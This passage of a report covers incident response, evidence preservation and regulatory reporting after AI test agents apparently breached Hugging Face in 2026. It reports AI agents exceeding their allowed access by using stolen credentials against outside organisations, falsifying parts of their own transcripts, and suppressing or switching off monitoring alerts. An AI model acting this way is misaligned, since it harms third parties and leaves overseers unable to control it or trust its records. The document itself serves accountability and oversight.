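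The 24-hour deadline is a matter of judgement, and a developer would still have to meet any shorter legal deadline. The threshold would have been met on 20 July as soon as responders found the credentials, before Hugging Face confirmed anything.

It might not have applied in May. Agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, but the team that noticed unauthorised internet access around that time may not have seen what the agents did online. The scale therefore requires staff to check, within 24 hours of any level 2 event, where the agent went, because a company could otherwise stay below its own threshold by not investigating.

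A low threshold will produce some false alarms. Recipients may waste a weekend on a breach that never happened, or learn to ignore the developer's messages. But a preliminary notice goes to one organisation rather than to the press, and the developer can withdraw it the next day. It would also help if the notice followed Xiyue's suggestions for a preliminary report by ranking the competing explanations, stating how confident the investigators are in each, and including any disagreement among the investigators.

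### Security incident or misalignment?

A response can also go wrong when the company misclassifies the incident. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it "initially understood" the incident "primarily as a security issue", because the agents had compromised a platform. It later concluded that the cause was misalignment, since its models had resorted to unintended methods to solve hard tasks.

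The incident was both a security problem and a case of misalignment, and the two call for different work. OpenAI's responders did the security work in early July, when they fixed the vulnerabilities, replaced the credentials and rebuilt the servers. If they had also treated the incident as misalignment, they would have asked whether the same model would look for another vulnerability and what it had done elsewhere. The people able to answer those questions worked in different teams.

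The mistake was easier to make in a hacking test, where activity that would look alarming anywhere else could look like part of the model's task. This may partly explain why on-call staff advised on 27 June that the test could continue, although OpenAI has not given this as a reason.

The security label also leaves out some affected parties. By September, OpenAI was reviewing its models' past activity more widely and had notified dozens of outside organisations, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some of the behaviour was what OpenAI calls "agent spam", where agents post material on other people's websites that someone then has to clean up. Agents can do this without breaking into anything, so a search for breaches could miss it.

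NIST's *AI Incident Response*, slides for a 2026 workshop, proposes separate guidance for attacks on AI systems and for misuse and malfunction. Under this division, the Hugging Face incident would be a malfunction for OpenAI and an ordinary intrusion for Hugging Face. The division makes sense for writing guidance, but a developer's incident form should allow more than one label. For any level 2 event, the incident lead should call both security and alignment staff, and neither team should be able to close the case alone. OpenAI drew a similar lesson in its technical report and plans to specify which safety and security staff must join the response to a misalignment incident.

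### Warnings that reach the top and stop there

The warning in late May didn't reach the right people, but OpenAI's top executives had received another one directly. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees emailed them with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

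The Times had seen the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection. Some staff had raised similar concerns about OpenAI's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company was committed to safety, took every report and concern seriously, had internal channels for raising them, and acted immediately on weaknesses that outside researchers reported. He also said that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve faster, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese account of the Times report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

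The two emails warned about a problem that turned out to matter in the incident. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning but did not run it on the tests involved. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The emails don't prove, however, that executives could have prevented the break-in.

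Executives receive many warnings, and most are not followed by a disaster. Delaying a safety test also has a downside, because the company learns later what its model can do. Executives can't reasonably be expected to act on every warning, but they can record a decision on every serious one, with a reason and the name of the person who made it. Internal channels are not enough to ensure this, because the two employees had already taken their concerns to the top of the company.

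They would have needed someone to appeal to. OpenAI employees told the Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. If so, an appeal within management would have gone to someone who knew little about the subject. OpenAI has a board committee that oversees safety and security independently of management. A rule letting any employee send the committee a rejected warning, and requiring it to answer within a week, would take little effort.

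### What companies and governments have rehearsed

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would run a response talk through an invented incident while a facilitator gives them new information. The US government held its first such exercise on AI security with private companies in 2024. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia, according to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. They worked through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information between organisations.

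CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook for government, industry and foreign partners. A second exercise tested a draft with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The main result was therefore a procedure for collaboration rather than an assessment of any company's performance.

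Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises* records that OpenAI took part in this series, along with Amazon, Microsoft, the FBI and the National Security Agency. OpenAI's difficulty in 2026 was passing information between its own teams, which an exercise between organisations is unlikely to reveal.

AI companies also rehearse privately. OpenAI told Axios that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" covering a range of scenarios, while Anthropic declined to comment. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at several companies are preparing for a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress before lawmakers respond. This is sensible preparation for the political consequences, but it doesn't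 help a hospital that has lost power find out whom to call.

### A tabletop exercise for the non-technical functions

A rehearsal can be short. In a 60-minute role-play from In-Q-Tel, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos, just as officials need the tool to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The exercise below takes 90 minutes and covers a developer's duties to outsiders.

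First, the facilitator chooses the players. The four leads attend, but the deputy runs the response because, in the scenario, the incident lead is on a flight. Someone from outside the response team plays the victim, and an observer records each decision and its time. The players bring the real plan and the real contact list.

The facilitator then reads out the scenario. It is Saturday evening. A developer is training an unreleased model to do office work, in an environment with no internet access. The facilitator hands out seven messages on a fixed schedule, whether or not the players have finished with the previous one:

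| Minute | Time in the story | Message | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Saturday 18:00 | An alert suggests that an agent has reached the internet. The engineer on call suspects a faulty filter. | The deputy takes command within 5 minutes of play. The team pauses the run unless it can show by 18:30 that the alert is false. |
| 10 | Saturday 19:00 | Logs contain a login to the booking system of a small freight company, which is not a customer. Nobody knows why. | The team declares level 3 and calls security staff, alignment staff and all four leads. |
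| 20 | Saturday 21:00 | The head of training wants to restart, because each lost day costs $2 million. | The players name the one person who can approve a restart, and record the decision. |
| 30 | Sunday 09:00 | The freight company writes to the general support address. Its lorries are going to the wrong depots. | The email reaches the affected-party contact within 5 minutes of play. Nobody denies responsibility. |
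| 40 | Sunday 11:00 | The legal lead receives a card: "Argue for waiting until we know the cause." | The team finishes a notice by minute 55 that separates facts from guesses. It leaves before 19:00 on Sunday. |
| 55 | Sunday 15:00 | A journalist asks about "hundreds of victims". | The communications lead confirms only what the team knows. The freight company has heard from the developer first. |
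| 65 | Sunday 17:00 | A researcher mentions that colleagues saw the same behaviour three weeks ago. | The incident lead orders a search for earlier victims and asks why the warning went no further. |

The last 15 minutes are for discussion. The person playing the freight company speaks first, explaining what they understood from the notice and what they still needed to know. The observer then goes through the pass marks. A late email is a fault to correct, but the team fails the exercise if it restarts the model without authority, sends no notice or cannot work out who is in charge. The facilitator has to set these marks beforehand, or the players will be tempted to grade themselves on effort.

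Each failure in an exercise needs an owner and a deadline for fixing it, and the team should repeat the failed part soon afterwards. Later exercises should use a different kind of harm, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, because a team that keeps rehearsing the Hugging Face incident will mostly get better at handling that one.

A tabletop exercise tests judgement, though the players know that nothing is at stake. It cannot show whether the logs exist or whether anyone responds when contacted. A developer can test its responsiveness at almost no cost by writing to its own public support address on a Saturday night, posing as a stranger whose computers an AI agent has broken into, and timing how long the message takes to reach the affected-party contact.

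## Preserving evidence for courts and investigators

By the time investigators ask a developer for its records, some may be gone because logs expire, test machines reset between runs, and engineers wipe systems an intruder has accessed. Most of the work of preserving evidence takes little time or money, but it has to happen before the records are lost.

One such request reached OpenAI on 3 August 2026, two weeks after the company linked its agents to the breach at Hugging Face. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states asked it to preserve 11 categories of material. These included everything about the intrusion and the unreleased model behind it, but also extended to earlier intrusions by any OpenAI model and any complaint about safeguards in testing. They warned that failing to act immediately could lead to sanctions for spoliation, the destruction or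 loss of evidence that one had a duty to keep.

### The first day

In American federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be long before one is filed. OpenAI's duty probably began by 20 July, since the victim it identified that day had already gone to law enforcement.

The first step is a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting material that may be needed in a lawsuit or investigation. The legal lead sends it to everyone who worked on the system and to the people who run the company's storage. It should be short enough to read on a phone:

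> An AI system under test may have entered another company's network. Do not delete, edit or overwrite anything connected with test [name], model [version] or the period from [date of first sign] to today. This includes drafts, notebooks and messages on personal phones. Do not retrain, rebuild or wipe a listed system until [name] confirms we have a copy. If anything has already been lost, tell [name] today. Reply to confirm you have read this.

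The second step is to suspend automatic deletion, because a memo has no effect on software that deletes on a timer. Google did not do this in an antitrust case over its app store. Employees' chats were deleted after 24 hours unless the employees saved them, and Google left that choice to them even after its duty to preserve evidence had begun. In 2023 a federal judge in California, James Donato, found that Google had failed to preserve evidence, and the jury was later told it could assume the missing chats would have hurt the company. An administrator should therefore switch off the timer centrally for everyone under the hold.

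Third, staff copy the records and calculate a hash of each copy. A hash is a short string of characters that a program derives from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, so two matching hashes taken years apart show that the copy is unchanged. Since 2017 the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a qualified person to certify a copy in writing on this basis, so an engineer usually doesn't have to testify that it is genuine. But a hash cannot reveal changes made before it was calculated, which is a good reason to calculate it on the first day.

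The fourth step is to log who handles the evidence, which lawyers call the chain of custody. For each item, the log records its source, hash and storage location, who copied it, and who has opened it since. The usual signs of a problem are a gap in the log, a hash that no longer matches, or an entry that someone wrote from memory a week later.

A developer should start a limited hold as soon as an AI system bypasses a security barrier, without waiting for evidence of a victim. OpenAI's agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May 2026. If the logs of that activity had expired after 30 days, they would have been deleted by 25 June, more than three weeks before OpenAI knew it had a victim. Most early holds will turn out to be unnecessary, so the legal lead should review them monthly and release those no longer needed. Otherwise storage fills up and staff learn to ignore hold notices.

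### What to keep in an AI case

A forensic team used to ordinary breaches will know to copy disks and network logs. It may not think to copy the model, or know that the test software discards the model's reasoning at the end of each run.

| Record | What it can show | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model weights (the numbers a model has learned) and version | Whether the same model repeats the behaviour | Further training overwrites the saved copy |
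| Prompts and settings | What staff asked the model to do, and which safeguards were off | Someone edits a shared settings file |
| Reasoning records | Why an agent appeared to act as it did | The system stores only final answers |
| Tool calls (an agent's commands to other software) and their results | What the agent did, step by step | The test machine resets after the run |
| Network logs | Which outside systems the agent reached | The logs expire |
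| Staff messages and decisions | Who knew what, and why they carried on | Chats delete themselves, or an employee leaves |

A model's name is not enough to identify it, because a developer may update the model several times under the same name. Even with the exact weights, investigators cannot simply replay an incident, because model outputs are partly random and hundreds of agents that influence each other will not do the same thing twice. Investigators therefore need the logs to establish what happened, although they can use the weights to run new experiments.

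Weights are also a developer's most valuable secret, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft. The evidence copy should stay in the company's most secure storage, with separate access permissions. The lawyers need only the copy's hash and its entry in the custody log.

The investigation of OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research shows how hard it can be to assemble a complete record. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, on terms agreed in advance. METR used the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each a step-by-step record of one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators had to reconstruct the timestamps. They told OpenAI that the first sets of data were incomplete, and OpenAI prepared a broader one for their third visit. Even then, they could not explain why a large share of the agents in two batches stopped early on 12 July. A log of system events or staff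 decisions might have quickly shown the reason. METR described OpenAI as very forthcoming, so the difficulty seems to have come from the scale of the incident rather than reluctance to help.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. A transcript is usually the best evidence of what an agent did, so investigators need a copy that the agents cannot alter. The developer can send each entry, as it occurs, to storage that accepts additions but no changes, under an account that no AI system can use. Network equipment outside the test environment should keep its own logs, so that investigators can compare them with the transcript. Nobody should correct discrepancies between the two records, because these are also evidence.

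Developers should keep raw records as well as the summaries their monitoring systems produce, because a summary may be wrong or incomplete. According to the complaint described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used within the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. METR told Congress that many developers also rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

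Staff messages are the most awkward category of evidence, because they may show that someone foresaw the problem. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. The full text, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), contains 16 requests. One asks OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and the next asks for all documents about those concerns. Those employees would presumably include the two who emailed executives months before the incident.

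Companies often wipe a laptop and close an account when someone leaves, so a legal hold has to cover departing employees. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in a dispute over confidential information. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that one of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research. That person's messages would matter to anyone examining the investigation.

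The subpoena also covers drafts and superseded versions. It defines the incident partly by an OpenAI blog post "as that blog post existed as of August 6, 2026", so a developer should save each version of its public statements. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI has to say who destroyed it, when, how and why. It must also tell the Attorney General immediately if it loses anything relevant.

Alabama's lawyers evidently wrote their subpoena with office documents in mind. Its default format is an image of each page at 300 dots per inch, delivered on a disc or an external hard drive, which doesn't suit a model's weights. The subpoena allows the two sides to agree on another arrangement, and a developer that has already thought about how an outsider could examine a model securely will be in a better position to propose one.

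### When repair destroys evidence

Some of the most effective repairs also destroy the most evidence. Rebuilding a server erases its disk, and switching it off erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of a running program. Retraining produces a different model from the one involved in the incident, and even a patch removes the weakness that investigators wanted to examine.

OpenAI's responders faced this problem after the outage in early July. At that point they were making repairs and had little reason to think about evidence, though there is no public sign that they destroyed anything important.

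Delaying a wipe to preserve evidence is dangerous mainly while the system is still connected to a network. Responders can cut off the machine's network access first and leave it running. They then copy its memory, followed by its disk, before wiping it. Many cloud services can copy a disk within minutes. If other teams need the service back, engineers can rebuild it on new machines while the old ones stay disconnected. As a simple safeguard, an organization can require the evidence copy's number on the repair form before anyone can approve a wipe.

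Sometimes there is no time to preserve evidence first. If an agent is interfering with a hospital's equipment, the incident lead should shut the agent down at once and write down what evidence the shutdown probably destroyed. A court is likely to be more forgiving of a recorded decision made to protect patients than of an unexplained gap in the evidence. Federal courts impose their harshest penalties for lost electronic records, such as judgment against the party that lost them, only when that party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

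After an incident, a developer can keep the model, change it or delete it. OpenAI decided to stop using its research model, which preserves the evidence as long as nobody deletes the weights. Without a copy of the model, no outsider could test the developer's explanation. Some people may feel that a model dangerous enough to withdraw is too dangerous to keep, but a sealed copy that nobody runs carries little risk apart from theft.

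The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve everything about the model and to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. The second request made investigation harder, apparently by accident, because investigators might need to run a very similar test to find out why the model behaved as it did. A developer in this position should ask the authorities for written agreement to specific experiments in a securely isolated environment, rather than assume that one request overrides the other.

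### Who gets to read the investigation

Legal privilege protects certain communications with lawyers, and work prepared for litigation, from disclosure. It does not protect the underlying facts, so sending a server log to a lawyer does not make it privileged. Companies that hire outside experts to investigate a breach often hope that privilege will cover the experts' report, but a ruling against the American bank Capital One showed how easily this protection can fail.

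In 2019 an intruder took data on about 106 million people who had applied for or held Capital One credit cards. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, for help with incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same work on the same payment terms, but Mandiant would now report to the lawyers. When customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, the bank argued that Mandiant had prepared it for litigation.

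In May 2020 John Anderson, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia, ordered Capital One to hand over the report because he concluded that the bank would have commissioned a substantially similar one even if nobody had threatened to sue. The earlier contract described the same work, and the bank had first paid for it from a retainer it classed as a business expense rather than a legal one. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. A district judge upheld the order the following month.

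A company can run two investigations after an incident, one to understand and repair the fault and another to help its lawyers prepare their case. Target, an American retailer, did this after a breach in 2013, and a federal court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the material from the lawyers' investigation. But the two investigations have to be truly separate. In 2021 a court in Washington ordered Clark Hill, a law firm that had suffered a breach, to disclose its consultants' report. Clark Hill said it had run two investigations, but the judge saw no evidence that the non-legal investigation had produced comparable findings.

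Running two investigations costs more, and tired engineers have to answer the same questions twice. The two teams may also reach different conclusions, since both have to interpret thousands of pages of an AI agent's reasoning. A worse danger is that the frank findings go into the confidential report and the engineers receive a bland one. Since 2020, some lawyers have even asked forensic firms not to write a report at all. Engineers might manage without one after a password theft, but an incident involving 1,200 agents is too complicated to fix from a spoken account.

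A frontier developer would usually do better to run one factual investigation and write it up on the assumption that outsiders will read it. Its lawyers can write a separate, much shorter memo on liability and legal strategy, which has a good claim to privilege. Trying to keep the facts confidential gains the developer little, because it will have to explain them to regulators and victims anyway. OpenAI has already published its own technical account and allowed METR to publish another.

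The best argument for two investigations is that staff may be less candid if they expect a plaintiff to read their words. This argument is stronger when individuals could face prosecution or the company expects very large claims. Investigators can reduce the problem by recording what people saw and did, and leaving judgements about fault to the lawyers' memo. They should also avoid marking everything "privileged". Alabama's subpoena requires OpenAI to list each document it withholds, with its date, author, recipients and the grounds for secrecy, and to keep the original unaltered. A company that withholds thousands of routine messages will have to justify withholding each one.

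### The order to keep deleted chats

Preserving evidence can also mean keeping data that a company promised people it would delete. The best-known example is an order in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Times alleged that they had used its articles without permission and wanted to see whether ChatGPT reproduced them. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The news organisations suing the company argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

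On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and most business customers who used OpenAI's API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with a contract under which OpenAI stored nothing.

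OpenAI objected that the order covered the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. It said the plaintiffs had only speculated about users deleting evidence, that compliance would take substantial engineering work, and that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. Some users tried to join the case to protect their own chats, but Wang denied their requests. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's appeal.

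In October 2025 Wang approved a joint request from the parties that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chats. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the news organisations had identified. The court later ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

The order lasted about four and a half months and affected far more people than the plaintiffs could have studied. OpenAI's objection was strong, but the court had some reason to be impatient, because deleted logs cannot be recovered and the company had not offered a narrower method that satisfied the court. A developer can reduce the risk of such an order by proposing its own limits early, such as a sample, a date range or a list of accounts. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, for example,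 the developer should be able to preserve that person's conversations and the results of a search for similar cases without keeping everyone's conversations.

When an AI agent breaks into another organisation, the developer's evidence may include data stolen from the victim. OpenAI's agents took credentials and code and reached five of Hugging Face's customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A victim will want the developer to delete any copies, but the developer may have a legal duty to keep them.

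Deleting a victim's data on request would be a mistake, even as a courtesy. The developer can instead encrypt the data, remove it from every working system and restrict access to two named people, or ask an independent forensic firm to hold it. The developer should tell the victim exactly what it is keeping and why. Revoking a stolen credential makes the stored copy much less dangerous, but there is no similar fix for a medical record. For that kind of data, the developer should ask the court or the investigating authority as soon as possible whether it would be enough to keep a description and a hash instead of the data.

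### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's case shows that a company can get into trouble over evidence it still has. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

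The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. It also alleges that OpenAI thwarted the state's investigation. The company allegedly answered subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" about selected incidents, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A company can fully comply with a legal hold, which bars it from destroying evidence, and still withhold that evidence from investigators.

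These are allegations, and a company can have legitimate reasons to answer narrowly. A full account might expose weaknesses that other organisations have not yet fixed, or name victims who asked for confidentiality. Companies and investigators also commonly negotiate over the scope of a subpoena. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had found.

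California is seeking court orders that would change how OpenAI works, repayments to consumers, the company's profits from the alleged violations, and penalties. Xinhua reports that the penalties are up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000, but they could be far higher if it counted every misleading statement or every person misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order restricting how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

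Much of the case will depend on internal records. California says that OpenAI ignored or missed warnings in the weeks before the attack and broke its own policies. To answer these claims, OpenAI will need to show what its staff saw in May and June, what they concluded and who decided that testing could continue. Good records could help OpenAI, for instance by showing that an engineer considered a warning carefully and had a sensible reason for carrying on.

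The two sides also describe the discovery differently. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's technical report, its own security alert came first, and the exchange with Hugging Face then revealed the connection. The original messages between the two companies, with reliable timestamps, should settle the order of events.

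The number of incidents is also in dispute. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Duball reports that the company had also sent notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. These figures need not contradict each other, because a single incident can affect several organisations or none. But without an explanation, the gap between 80 and 27 looks like concealment. A developer can prepare for this by keeping one register of all its incidents that records the definition it used, the evidence for each incident and the people it has told.

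## Reporting to regulators

Once a developer knows roughly what its system did, it has to decide which authorities to tell and how soon. The law often provided little guidance on this for the break-ins of 2026. California was the only American state with a reporting law for frontier developers in force that year, and its officials concluded that the law did not cover the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI did report the incident to the European Union, though commentators still disagree about whether it had to.

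These laws set short deadlines, but their definitions are the weak point, because most of the events they list involve a death, an injury or enormous damage.

### Seven reporting duties

Laws about AI incidents are recent. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since passed laws on "critical safety incidents". Older laws on personal data and securities can also apply when an AI system causes an incident.

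| Law | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
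| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours | A state agency |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Duty since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
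| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Formally since 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed some of the high-risk rules | A serious incident that a high-risk system caused or probably caused | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest cases | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
| GDPR, Article 33 | In force since 2018 | Becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours where feasible | Data protection authority |
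| US securities rules, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | In force since December 2023 | Deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Four business days | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in a public filing |

When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. New York's 72 hours start when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, according to a summary of the act by IRMI, an insurance publisher. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). If a developer had strong evidence on 1 March and confirmation on 20 March, its report would be due by 4 March in New York and by 4 April in California, 15 days after confirmation.

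*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty for failing to report. Members of the public can also file reports, so a company that finds an AI agent in its network could itself alert the state.

The EU's deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents come from its code of practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act itself gives no number of days. A company that signs the code agrees to send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. The count starts when the company learns that its model was involved.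 It then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed the chapter with these deadlines, and Meta refused to sign.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets credit. A frontier developer has to report incidents under Article 73 only if it supplies such a system itself. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to defer certain high-risk obligations, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet.

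The American securities rule applies to publicly traded companies and covers incidents on their own computer systems. Google, Meta and Microsoft are already subject to it. Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026 and will have to prepare to comply with the rule.

The laws also differ in how much they ask for and in what they can do to a company that stays silent:

| Law | What the first report contains | Maximum penalty |
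|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same four items | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Article 55 and the code | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and the evidence of its role, the company's response | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
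| Article 73 | What the company knows so far, with a complete report to follow | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| GDPR | The kind of breach, roughly how many people and records it affects, likely consequences, countermeasures, a contact | €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US securities rules | Nature, scope and timing, and the effect on the company | Depends on the case |

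Illinois, like the other two states, requires reports to include little more than a date and a brief summary. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the reporting duty, so a victim cannot sue a developer for failing to report.

Developers must meet these deadlines even if they are still uncertain about what happened. California and New York let a developer amend its report later, and the GDPR lets it provide information in phases. Article 73 explicitly permits an incomplete first report, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A report under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which describes the European Commission's reporting template.

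### The Hugging Face incident under each law

OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July 2026, so its own deadlines would have run from that day.

| Law | Did anyone have to report? | Why | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, according to state officials | Nobody was hurt, and officials did not think it met the test for a deceptive model | 4 August, had it applied |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Not yet in force, and the definition is the same | 23 July, had it applied |
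| Illinois SB 315 | No | Not yet in force, and the definition is the same | 23 July, had it applied |
| Article 55 and the code | Yes, OpenAI | It had signed a code that lists cyberattacks | 25 July |
| Article 73 | No | An agent in a hacking test is not a high-risk system | None |
| GDPR | Possibly Hugging Face or its customers | It depends on whether the agents reached Europeans' personal data | 72 hours after the responsible company became aware |
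| US securities rules | No | Both companies were privately held | None |

The GDPR defines a breach by what happened to the data, as HSF Kramer explains, and an attack by an AI agent counts in the same way as an attack by a person. The company that caused the breach had nothing to report under the GDPR, because the duty to notify falls on whoever was responsible for the data. For the customer datasets that the agents reached, the customers may have been responsible, with Hugging Face only storing the data for them. In that case, Hugging Face would have had to tell those customers, who would have had to decide whether to notify a regulator.

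Some victims have further deadlines under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. If an AI agent broke into a hospital, the hospital could therefore owe all three reports before it knew whose agent it was.

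### Why the state laws did not clearly apply

The most careful analysis of the state laws is by Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The three states define a critical safety incident identically, as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
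- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round controls or monitoring

Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining criterion is deception, which must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

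Arnold and Llerena thought the agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents may simply have used every means available to solve their tasks, and in July there was no public evidence that they had hidden what they were doing. Such evidence appeared in August, when METR reported that agents had falsified parts of some of their own transcripts.

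The condition about evaluations was arguably met as well. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that OpenAI had designed its hacking test to elicit an attack on a real company. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the law more narrowly than its text does, as covering only incidents outside an evaluation.

Catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with limited financial loss and no injuries is far less severe than one that kills 50 people. Better hacking skills make a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models.

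There is a fair argument that the incident did reveal something about catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ways a model might cause a catastrophe, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. In August, OpenAI itself described its models' hacking abilities as "cyber-critical", which strengthens the argument.

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The office later said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

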